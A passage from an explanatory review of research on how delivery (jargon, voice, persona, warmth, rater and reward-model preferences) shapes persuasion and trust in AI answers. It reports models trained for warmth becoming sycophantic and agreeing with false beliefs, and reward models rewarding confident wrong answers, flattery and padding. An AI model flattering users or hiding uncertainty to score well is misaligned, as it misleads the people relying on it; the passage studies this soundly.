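Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons to expect true statements to be easier to read. One is that there are many possible false figures for the height of a pyramid but only one true one, so people should meet the true figure more often. *Truth feels easy*, which reports five experiments with 712 participants, found that people read statements they knew to be true more easily than ones they knew to be false, but found no such difference when people didn't know whether the statements were true. Ease may therefore reflect what a reader already knows, which makes it little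 help in judging the answer to an unfamiliar question. It is even less help if the answer comes from a chatbot that writes equally smooth prose whether it is right or wrong.

### Why jargon can make a bad explanation more satisfying

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to test whether technical terms that readers don't understand always make an explanation less appealing, as they would if only ease of reading mattered.

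In the first three, people read explanations of scientific phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation only restated the connection: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete explanation described each step from static electricity to the release of light, and a minimal one fell between the two. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced some of the text with it. With replacement, the circular explanation became "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released", which was about as long as the original.

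The table shows how jargon changed people's ratings compared with the plain version. Each experiment had about 735 participants.

| Explanation | Jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replaced plain text | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Added | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Minimal | Replaced plain text | −0.31 | −0.94 |
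| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain text | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The second row is the most informative, because people found the explanation harder to understand but more satisfying. Neither fluency nor length can explain that result, since the two versions were about equally long. Fluency could explain the results for complete explanations, where replacing clear text with jargon lowered ratings of both understanding and satisfaction.

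Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when an explanation has a gap and assume the jargon fills it. Someone who reads that burning scented candles causes bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" may not know what these mechanisms are, but she can assume they connect candles to cancer. A complete explanation has no such gap for jargon to fill.

To test this, they asked another 1,014 people how incomplete each explanation was. Jargon made circular explanations seem more complete and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80 points, but it did not raise satisfaction with explanations that were already complete. In two further experiments, made-up words such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying, so people did not need to know the terms for jargon to have this effect.

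Jargon had less of an advantage when people had to use an explanation or write one. Its advantage fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55 when they had to answer a follow-up question about a circular explanation, and from about 1.1 points to 0.5 when they had to write an explanation of their own. Jargon had also made them more confident that they could explain the phenomenon themselves, but among 374 people who wrote good-quality explanations, only 22.3% of those written after reading jargon contained any jargon. These tasks probably exposed gaps in the explanations people had read, though they may also have made people more critical in general.

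Jargon might instead work by making the source seem expert. Cruz and Lombrozo doubt that this is the main reason, because jargon also made the source of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying. Their argument isn't conclusive, because dual-process theories predict that a sign of expertise will have more influence when readers find little in the content to judge, as in a circular explanation.

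Jargon may also change the content of a message, not just its delivery. "Charged leptons collide" makes a claim that the plain sentence about candy does not, even if most readers can't evaluate it. This makes jargon different from a placebic explanation that merely repeats the answer. Cruz and Lombrozo also say that readers who respond to jargon need not be irrational, since a technical term can suggest that the phenomenon has an underlying cause that experts understand. The first three experiments used only three topics and mainly measured satisfaction, so they leave open how much jargon changes what people believe.

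### When AI rewrites people's opinions

When people ask an AI system to improve their writing, it may change more than the quality of the prose. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. The writers rated their agreement with each proposal, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three responses. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

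The researchers showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people without mentioning AI. On 100-point scales, these readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. They were also more likely to assume that the writers were well educated and native speakers of English. Overall, AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate compared with what the writers said about themselves.

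Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions. Across 20 ratings, the average distortion was 10.2 points when the AI had worked from bullet points and 4.8 points when it had rewritten the person's full paragraph, so even the rewrites changed how readers saw the writer.

A later experiment tested whether the AI paragraphs were more persuasive than the human ones. Its 7,996 readers gave their opinions before and after reading paragraphs from 400 pairs, each with a human and an AI version of the same person's view. The researchers chose the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. In a separate experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author. They believed the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it.

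| Pairs | AI's advantage in attitude change, in points | AI's advantage in money entrusted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.41 | 1.56p |
| Low distortion | About 0 | 0.58p |
| High distortion | 2.87 | 2.49p |

The AI paragraphs were more persuasive overall, and their advantage grew with distortion. (The study reports only that the difference for low-distortion pairs was not significant, with p = 0.88, but the other two figures imply that it was close to zero.)

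This advantage can't be attributed to polish, because the AI wrote these paragraphs from bullet points and could add its own facts and arguments. The distortion score also combined changes in clarity and in how informative, confident and extreme the text seemed, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean better prose.

The comparison between high and low distortion has another problem, because the researchers selected the pairs by their ratings instead of assigning distortion at random. Distortion tended to be greater when the person's own paragraph was weaker, so the AI's larger advantage in the high-distortion pairs may be partly due to weak human paragraphs. The lack of an advantage in the low-distortion pairs also doesn't show that polish has no effect, since readers saw little difference in clarity between those versions.

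To isolate the effect of polish, an experiment would need rewrites that keep every claim and a measure of how they change readers' attitudes. Modzelewski and colleagues checked whether AI rewrites preserved the original content, but they tested whether language models could detect the persuasion, not how human readers responded. Rewrites meant to be subtler lowered the detectors' scores by about 20% on average.

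Keeping the writer's view intact is also difficult. When Röttger and colleagues instructed the AI not to distort the writer's position, it still made people seem more extreme, and the reduction was not significant (6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without, p = 0.08). In a separate study, new writers who were warned about the problem did not edit more, although most of the original 1,501 writers had disliked the idea of seeming more extreme.

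A third method worked better. The AI wrote several paragraphs, and a model trained on readers' ratings picked the one that seemed closest to the writer's own position. This cut the increase in extremity to 3.4 points, but reduced the gains in clarity and confidence by about 27% each. Writers strictly preferred the selected AI paragraphs to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without selection.

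## Voice, humanlike persona and warmth

An AI system can give the same advice in writing or aloud, with or without a human name, and in a friendly or businesslike manner. Experiments usually find that people like the more humanlike versions better. Effects on what people believe or choose are much smaller or undetectable. However, many of the studies are small, and several changed what the AI said as well as how it was presented.

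### What speech adds and takes away

A spoken answer carries information that text leaves out. An adviser can sound sure when speaking quickly and evenly, or doubtful when pausing, even if the words are the same. An accent may suggest a region or level of education, which some listeners will take as a sign of how much the speaker knows. Speech can also create a sense of presence, the feeling that someone is there, which may make a message harder to ignore than it would be in text.

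Listeners can't reread a message or set their own pace, which should matter more when the message is hard to follow. Chaiken (1975) tested that prediction in a thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, supervised by the psychologist Alice Eagly. Chaiken and Eagly published on the same question the following year.

In the experiment, 252 students learned about a company that had stopped paying its workers a Christmas bonus. They then received a message supporting the company, supposedly by a law student, as a transcript, an audiotape or a videotape. The message had an easy and a difficult version, which made the same three arguments. The easy version averaged about 20 words per sentence, while the difficult one averaged about 30 and used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". The table shows how far the students'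 opinions moved on a 15-point scale, compared with those of students who received no message.

| Version | Print | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Difficult | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The easy version persuaded most on video and the difficult one in print, and this interaction was significant (p < 0.001). In the individual comparisons, however, the only difference between media that was significant at Chaiken's strict 1% threshold was that the difficult version persuaded more in print than on audiotape.

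Readers also remembered more, recalling an average of 2.4 of the three arguments, compared with about 2.0 for those who listened or watched. They had seven minutes, the length of the tapes, but 955 words take about four minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so they had time to reread. Students who got the difficult version on tape also found the experience less pleasant. Among those who listened or watched, the effect of difficulty disappeared once Chaiken adjusted for both memory and pleasantness. She had not assigned either one at random, so this supports her explanation but doesn't prove it.

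An actor recorded each tape twice, once confidently and once hesitantly. Students noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect how far their opinions moved, which was about 3.8 points with the confident tapes and 3.2 with the hesitant ones. Chaiken describes an earlier experiment by London in which an actor mouthed the words to a single soundtrack while using confident, neutral or doubtful gestures, so only his body language varied. The more confident his gestures were, the more he persuaded people.

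In a later study, *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, Corston and Colman (2008) gave 108 students the same health warning in print, on audiotape or on video. Recall was worse with video than with print or audiotape, and the speaker's face may have been a distraction. Hearing the words was no great handicap in this case, which complicates the idea that print is easier to take in.

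A voice or face can also make people's opinion of the speaker count for more. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), a textbook chapter, recommends live or video presentation for speakers the audience likes, and print or audio for those it likes less. If this holds for AI, a lifelike video presenter could help a system people already like and harm one they distrust.

The medium may also change the effect of other cues. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* found that the effect of a powerful or powerless style of speech on people's attitudes to a recommendation depended on whether they received the message in print, audio or video, but the style's effect on their ratings of the speaker did not. Results about hedges in written AI answers may therefore not apply to spoken ones.

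### Video compared with a transcript

Chaiken used one legal case, so her results could depend on something specific to that case. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 clips with 7,609 Americans in two experiments. One used 48 political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, people watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or saw nothing. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

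| Comparison | Outcome | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video against transcript | Belief that the event took place | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Video against transcript | Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Video against transcript | Willingness to share | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Transcript against nothing | Agreement with the message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video had a clear advantage in convincing people that an event had happened, but a much smaller one in changing their attitudes. This is sensible, because a recording of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college is good evidence that he called for it, but no evidence that college should be free. Convincing AI-generated video was much rarer in 2021, so video may now do less to persuade people that an event happened.

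The effect that video added over text on attitudes was small, but it was a large share of the video's total effect. Reading the transcript of an advertisement moved people by 0.07 standard deviations and watching it added another 0.08, so about half of the video's effect came from something other than the information in the transcript. For the COVID-19 clips, the share was about 44%. Wittenberg and colleagues could not tell which features of the videos were responsible. They also point out that transcripts are awkward to read, and that a well-written article might have come closer to the video's effect.

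### Two voices reading the same script

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) compared two voices for an imitation AI symptom checker, which avoids the differences between listening and reading. The 81 participants read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms in everyday German. For each one, they chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence, heard the AI's recommendation and decided again.

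The researchers had written a short explanation for every possible diagnosis, and two synthetic voices read it. One was expressive, with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm". The other was flat, slightly slower and lower in pitch. Both played at the same loudness, and each participant heard four recommendations in each voice. Half the recommendations agreed with the participant's first choice and half contradicted it.

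People rated the expressive voice as more human, warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, though no more competent. The voice had no significant effect on their decisions, but what the AI recommended had a large effect. They changed their diagnosis after 45.7% of the recommendations that contradicted it and 1.2% of those that agreed with it.

The evidence that voice had no effect is stronger for confidence than for the choice of diagnosis. Based on the published interval, the average shift in confidence differed between the voices by at most about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Each voice delivered only about 162 recommendations that contradicted a diagnosis, so the difference in how often people switched diagnoses has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. A voice that persuaded an extra one in twenty people could easily have gone undetected.

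The "ähm" may also have worked against the expressive voice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which such pauses affected how confident a speaker sounded. If the hesitations made the AI seem unsure while its warmth made it seem trustworthy, the two effects could have cancelled out. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, and newer systems can sound more human than either.

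Other evidence on voices is mixed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues, the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even when the options stayed the same. They also describe a research survey that concludes that people generally prefer humanlike voices to synthetic ones, but that effects on behaviour are inconsistent.

Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* reports a field experiment with voice chatbots and real customers. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a flirtatious one, and the apparent age of the voice made no overall difference. The best voice varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and the day of the week, though with so many subgroups some of these differences may be due to chance. The experiment also varied the phrasing of the requests, and plain statements outperformed questions.

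### Spoken conversations

In a live conversation, the AI composes its replies as it goes, so researchers can fix its instructions but not its words. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or to take no particular position. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

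On an 11-point scale, the conversations moved people 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model argued for that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it argued for that one. When the model had no assigned position, the conversations moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Spoken AI conversations can therefore change opinions, but no group had a written conversation, so the study can't show whether the voice contributed.

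The content also differed between the groups in ways the researchers had not requested. The model used evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued "not far enough" and 88% when it argued "too far". It also hedged much more often and was more likely to change the subject when it argued "too far".

Changing the medium can also change what people say. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, and students who spoke explored a wider range of ideas. If spoken debates were found to change more minds, those additional ideas might be the reason.

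A spoken conversation differs from a written message in more than voice, because the AI can respond to objections only in the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a typed conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was 52% with GPT-4.5. Both formats used text, so a voice assistant could be more persuasive than a leaflet by a similar margin even if its voice had no effect.

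A few studies include both speech and text but are too small to compare the two well. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people talked with an AI persuader aloud and 32 had typed conversations of the same number of turns. Both groups changed their views more than a control group. With groups this small, researchers can reliably detect a difference between speech and text only if it is about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The people who talked aloud also saw a transcript, so the study did not test speech alone. Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiment comparing AI with expert human persuaders used only text, and they caution that speech differs from text in more than how fast it conveys information.

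A better test would have the AI write every reply in the same way for everyone, then either display it or read it aloud. People speak differently from how they type, so their messages would still differ between the two conditions, and so would the AI's replies to them. Researchers could reduce this problem by having everyone type their messages.

### Names, faces and the word "I"

A persona is the character an AI system presents to its users. It may include a name, a face, a personality and a way of referring to itself. Each can suggest facts that the answer doesn't state. The name "Hannah" with a photograph of a woman in her fifties suggests an age and a sex, and some readers will infer experience from the age. An experiment that compares Hannah with an unnamed chatbot therefore needs several names and faces, or it may measure the effect of seeming middle-aged instead of seeming human.

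The word "I" is easier to isolate because "I recommend replacing the machine" and "The system recommends replacing the machine" give the same advice. Sentences that claim personal experience, such as "I've seen a lot of these bearings fail", also change the content of the message.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, ran an early large experiment on whether a chatbot should call itself "I", with 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90. An imitation chatbot called itself either "I" or "the system", and its answers appeared either as text alone or as text with a voice reading it aloud. The voice made the chatbot seem more human and its information seem more accurate. Saying "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only for one of the topics.

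People rated how accurate the answers were, which doesn't show whether they would have acted on them. Those who got the voice also read and heard the same words at once. That may make a sentence easier to take in, which could make it seem more accurate whether or not the voice sounds human.

A company can also build a persona outside the conversation through how it describes its product. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 people either no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions or remembering things. Their average rating was 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups.

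In a second experiment, 604 people saw the same videos or none, then answered factual questions with the help of an AI system. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance and planted errors and contradictions in some of them. The videos again changed people's beliefs about the mental capacities of language models, but had no detectable effect on overall reliance. However, people who had seen the machine video, which explained how a model predicts the next word, relied less on self-contradictory answers than the other participants did. This effect may have come from learning how AI works rather than from seeing it as less humanlike.

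Boissin and colleagues found a similar result in their conspiracy debates, where GPT-4o was not significantly more persuasive with a humanlike writing style than with a neutral one. Good experiments on names and faces are harder to find, particularly ones that measure reliance.

### Personality and charitable giving

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested eight chatbot personalities on 360 people in Britain and the European Union. GPT-4o played a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity and chatted with each person for three minutes. Its instructions made it optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, in every combination. Each person then received an imaginary €10 and said how much they would donate.

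Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to pessimistic fundraisers than to optimistic ones, but this difference was also just short of significant (p = 0.053, calculated from the published test statistic). Authority and reasoning style made no detectable difference. With about 180 people on each side of a comparison, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

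The personalities had clearer effects on how people felt. People found the pessimistic fundraisers less trustworthy (by 0.22 points) and less competent (by 0.37 points) than the optimistic ones, and the pessimistic ones left them in a worse mood. People also found the rational fundraisers more competent than the emotional ones.

People who trusted the fundraiser more also gave more. Each additional point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each point of competence with €0.92. If these figures described cause and effect, the pessimists' lower ratings would have cost them about

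0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92 ≈ €0.55

per person. They received slightly more than the optimists instead. Some other effect of pessimism may have outweighed the loss of trust. Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave in order to relieve the bad mood, though they did not test this. Or the link between trust and giving may run partly the other way, with people who already wanted to help the animals thinking better of the fundraiser.

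The study doesn't separate personality from content. The rational fundraisers were told to use statistics and the emotional ones to tell personal stories. Pessimists were told to talk about loss and death without mentioning hope, while optimists described successes. All could invent facts. A person who gives after hearing that animals are dying may be responding to the claim rather than the gloomy manner.

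People also did not reliably recognise some of the intended personalities. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether the fundraiser was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% identified whether it was authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive fundraisers as submissive. The finding that authority did not affect donations is therefore weak evidence that an authoritative manner makes no difference.

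### Friendly wording and warm models

Warmth can be a friendly wrapper around an unchanged answer, or it can affect the answer itself. Suppose someone who is fond of her old washing machine asks whether to repair it. She might get any of these replies:

- **Plain:** "Replace it. The repair would cost about half the price of a new machine."
- **Friendly wrapper:** "I'm sorry, that's bad luck. Replace it. The repair would cost about half the price of a new machine."
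- **Warm model:** "I'm sorry, I can tell how much you love that machine. Repairing it sounds like a lovely way to keep it going."

The second reply changes only the delivery. The third has dropped the cost and reversed the advice, probably because agreement seemed kinder.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer answers and then tested the models' accuracy. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models made more factual errors and gave more bad medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

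An experiment that gives some people a warm model and others the original therefore changes the content as well as the tone. Suppose people accept 80% of an AI's answers whatever its tone. If the original model is wrong 15% of the time and the warm one 30%, people will accept a wrong answer in 12% of cases with the original and 24% with the warm one. Reliance on wrong answers would double even though the tone had no effect on whether people accepted an answer.

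To study warmth alone, researchers can take answers from one model and add friendly sentences that make no claims about the subject. A third version with equally long neutral sentences, such as "Thank you for your question about your washing machine", would control for length. If friendly wording leads people to use a rule of thumb of the kind Chaiken (1980) described, they should agree more with the answers but remember the arguments equally well and rate them as equally strong.

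Few experiments on AI answers take all these steps and also measure belief or reliance. The symptom checker experiment with two voices comes closest, since it changed how warm the AI sounded without changing the explanation. Frantzi and colleagues also cite research in which conversations with neutral models increased trust and perceived authenticity but did not change attitudes, so friendliness may sometimes make an AI seem less sincere.

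Their own data offer indirect evidence. They used another AI model to code the transcripts, and classed a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion and avoided seriously challenging it. People in sycophantic conversations enjoyed them more, felt that the chatbot agreed with them more, and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change significantly more or less.

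That last finding is weak. The estimated effect on opinions was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.54 to 0.44. This range includes effects as large as the shift the model produced when arguing that feminism had gone too far. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, leaving only about 40 others for comparison. The main analysis also scored opinions from "not far enough" to "too far" whichever side the model took. If the researchers used the same scoring here, sycophancy could have made the model more persuasive on both sides, and the two effects would have largely cancelled out.

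### Liking an AI and acting on its advice

The next table compares effects on people's impressions with effects on what they believed or did.

| Study | Comparison | Same AI answers? | Impressions | Belief, choice or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Expressive or flat voice | Yes | Expressive voice warmer and more trustworthy | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues | AI described as companion, tool or machine, or not at all | Yes | More mental capacities after companion video | No overall difference |
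| Genç and colleagues | Optimistic or pessimistic fundraiser | No | Optimist more trusted | Pessimist received slightly more (not significant) |
| Frantzi and colleagues | More or less sycophantic conversations | No | Sycophantic ones more enjoyable and convincing | No significant difference |

One explanation is that people can enjoy a voice or manner without taking it as a reason to believe the message. A commuter, for example, may prefer one recorded announcer to another without trusting that announcer's train times any more.

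The pattern could also arise if warmth affects reliance only weakly. Suppose a warm voice raises trust by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of trust raises reliance by 0.3. The effect on reliance would be 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment in which each person heard only one voice would need about 700 people per group to detect it reliably. None of the studies in the table had groups that large. Some also measured impressions in a way that makes differences easier to find. In the symptom-checker study, for instance, participants rated the two voices after hearing a sample of each again, which encourages comparison.

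The experiments were also short. The fundraisers had three minutes, and the conversations about feminism lasted about ten. A pleasant persona may influence people mostly by bringing them back, so that over a year they hear far more of the AI's advice than they would from a duller system. People may also come to trust a familiar AI in a way they don't trust a new one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and that messages from friends or doctors can be unusually effective. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show whether an AI companion that someone has talked to for months has a similar advantage.

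### When warmth is a reason to listen

Warmth can be relevant to whether someone should take advice, because she needs to know whether the adviser cares about her interests as well as whether he understands the subject. A washing machine repairman who asks how much washing she does and seems sorry to bring bad news gives her some evidence that he isn't just after a sale. A dishonest repairman can also be charming, but it is hard to fake concern for long with someone who knows him.

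An AI's warmth is weaker evidence of goodwill, because a company can make a model sound caring with a line of instructions, whether or not the model favours the company's own products. A better sign would be advice that costs the company money, such as recommending a cheap repair when the company sells new machines. The results on warmth training suggest that, among otherwise similar models, the warmest might deserve slightly less trust on questions of fact.

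The case for warmth is stronger when the question isn't mainly factual. Someone who has just lost a parent and asks an AI how to get through the funeral may want comfort as well as information, and a gentle reply gives her part of what she asked for. She may also be right to prefer advice that shows attention to her feelings, because good advice here depends on them. If that attention changes what the AI recommends, it is part of the message's content rather than its delivery.

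An experiment could test whether people use warmth as evidence of goodwill. Researchers would give everyone the same recommendation to replace a machine with a worn drum bearing, in friendly or neutral wording, and tell half of each group that the adviser earns a commission on new machines. If people do use warmth this way, it should affect them more when they have a reason to question the adviser's motives. If warmth affected them just as much when the adviser had nothing to gain, or made them more certain that the bearing had worn out, concern about motives would be a poor explanation for its effect.

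## When human raters and AI judges reward delivery

Developers train many chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. If the people who judge them respond to delivery, training can build a liked style into the chatbot. The process usually has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. An AI model can also do this job.
2. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts what raters would choose.
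3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

### From a rater's choice to a training incentive

Most reward models use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If a and b are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses the one with score a is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), which means that a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

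Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally correct answers about washing machines. The answers in each pair differ only in how confident they sound, and raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the more confident answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If raters had no preference, the gap would be zero.

Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. One simple method has the chatbot write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When the answers are equally correct, this method picks a confident one every time, rather than 60% of the time.

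Reinforcement learning, the more common method, adjusts the chatbot itself to raise its scores. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original chatbot. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(0.41/β). A chatbot that initially used each version half the time would then use the confident one 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% if β is 0.1.

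The same incentive can favour wrong answers. Raters might choose a correct answer over a wrong one only 55% of the time on questions they can't easily check, which gives correctness a score advantage of 0.20. If the advantages of confidence and correctness are additive, a confident wrong answer scores about 0.2 points higher than a plain correct one.

### Raters and assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study, found that raters reported fewer errors in assertive answers. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. The tasks were to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. One group of paid raters marked errors in the answers, another scored their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they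 were. The researchers checked some answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers where the model refused the task.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

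Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did when answers were cautious, but only about a tenth as many when answers were assertive. They missed most of the errors even though they were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Comparing the raters with the researchers partly corrects for this, but the researchers checked only 300 answers, or about 60 per instruction. The raters' undercount was 17 points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, roughly twice the standard error of that difference.

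More assertive answers tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assured. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. Training a chatbot on such scores would discourage refusals more than mistakes.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

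### What reward models score highly

More recent studies have tested reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used GPT-4o to make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or laid out as lists. GPT-4o then rewrote each result without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair had been through a rewrite. Four reward models and three AI evaluators judged the pairs. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

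The models' choices conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with the human raters' choices. The AI evaluators chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Lists were an exception, since people liked them nearly as much as the reward models did.

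The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the models' training data. When only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. But on the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices about jargon differed from people's more than half the time. A slight preference for jargon in the training data may therefore have become much stronger in the models, although the training pairs also differed in other ways.

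Some rewrites changed the content as well as the delivery. In the published example of a longer answer about exercise, the rewrite added a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about a stress hormone. A reward model that scores this version higher may be doing so because of the extra claims.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests expressed confidence more cleanly. It gave five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, the same answers with and without an opening phrase that expressed doubt. When the answer was wrong, all five models tended to score the version without the phrase higher. When the answer was right, adding the phrase made the models less likely to score that answer above a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

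A reward model that penalises doubt in wrong answers favours a chatbot that hides its uncertainty when readers most need to know about it. Human ratings could create the same incentive, because people were less willing to use an AI system that expressed doubt in the first person.

Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without retraining the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

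### Length in newer reward models

Older reward models often favoured long answers, but several newer ones favour short ones. Fein and colleagues tested five models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer with two correct ones, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. The oldest model picked the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above it.

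Removing the preference for length is difficult because length is sometimes useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which two corrections for length made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall. On questions where people wanted a longer answer, the corrections more than doubled the failure rate.

Training can also make answers longer without a reward model that has learned from raters. Some developers instead score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do or avoid. In another study that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes, 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and the model's answers grew longer during training.

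Reward models can respond to formatting too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs as features that can raise a score regardless of how helpful the answer is.

### Style adjustments in public rankings

Public rankings of chatbots face the same problem, because many of them also rely on comparisons between pairs of answers. In 2024, the organisers of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

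ln(P / (1 − P)) = (a − b) + γ × (difference in style)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two chatbots, and γ is how much style affects people's choices, estimated from all the votes. Suppose one chatbot wins 60% of votes against another, a gap of 0.41, but writes longer answers. If the extra length normally adds 0.30, the adjusted gap is 0.11, so the first chatbot would win only about 53% of votes if both answered in the same style.

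AlpacaEval, a ranking that uses an AI judge, also added a correction for length in 2024. Fein and colleagues were still using it in 2026, when they found that their own length correction improved the length-adjusted results of four of their five reward models.

These adjustments are estimated from ordinary answers, not from experiments that hold content constant. If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, controlling for length removes some of the credit for that information. The adjusted ranking is more useful for spotting a chatbot that wins by padding its answers than for deciding which chatbot people would rather use.

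### Explanations shown to AI judges

AI models also read AI output when they judge answers or exchange messages with other models. Experiments on them resemble those on people, but findings about one may not hold for the other.

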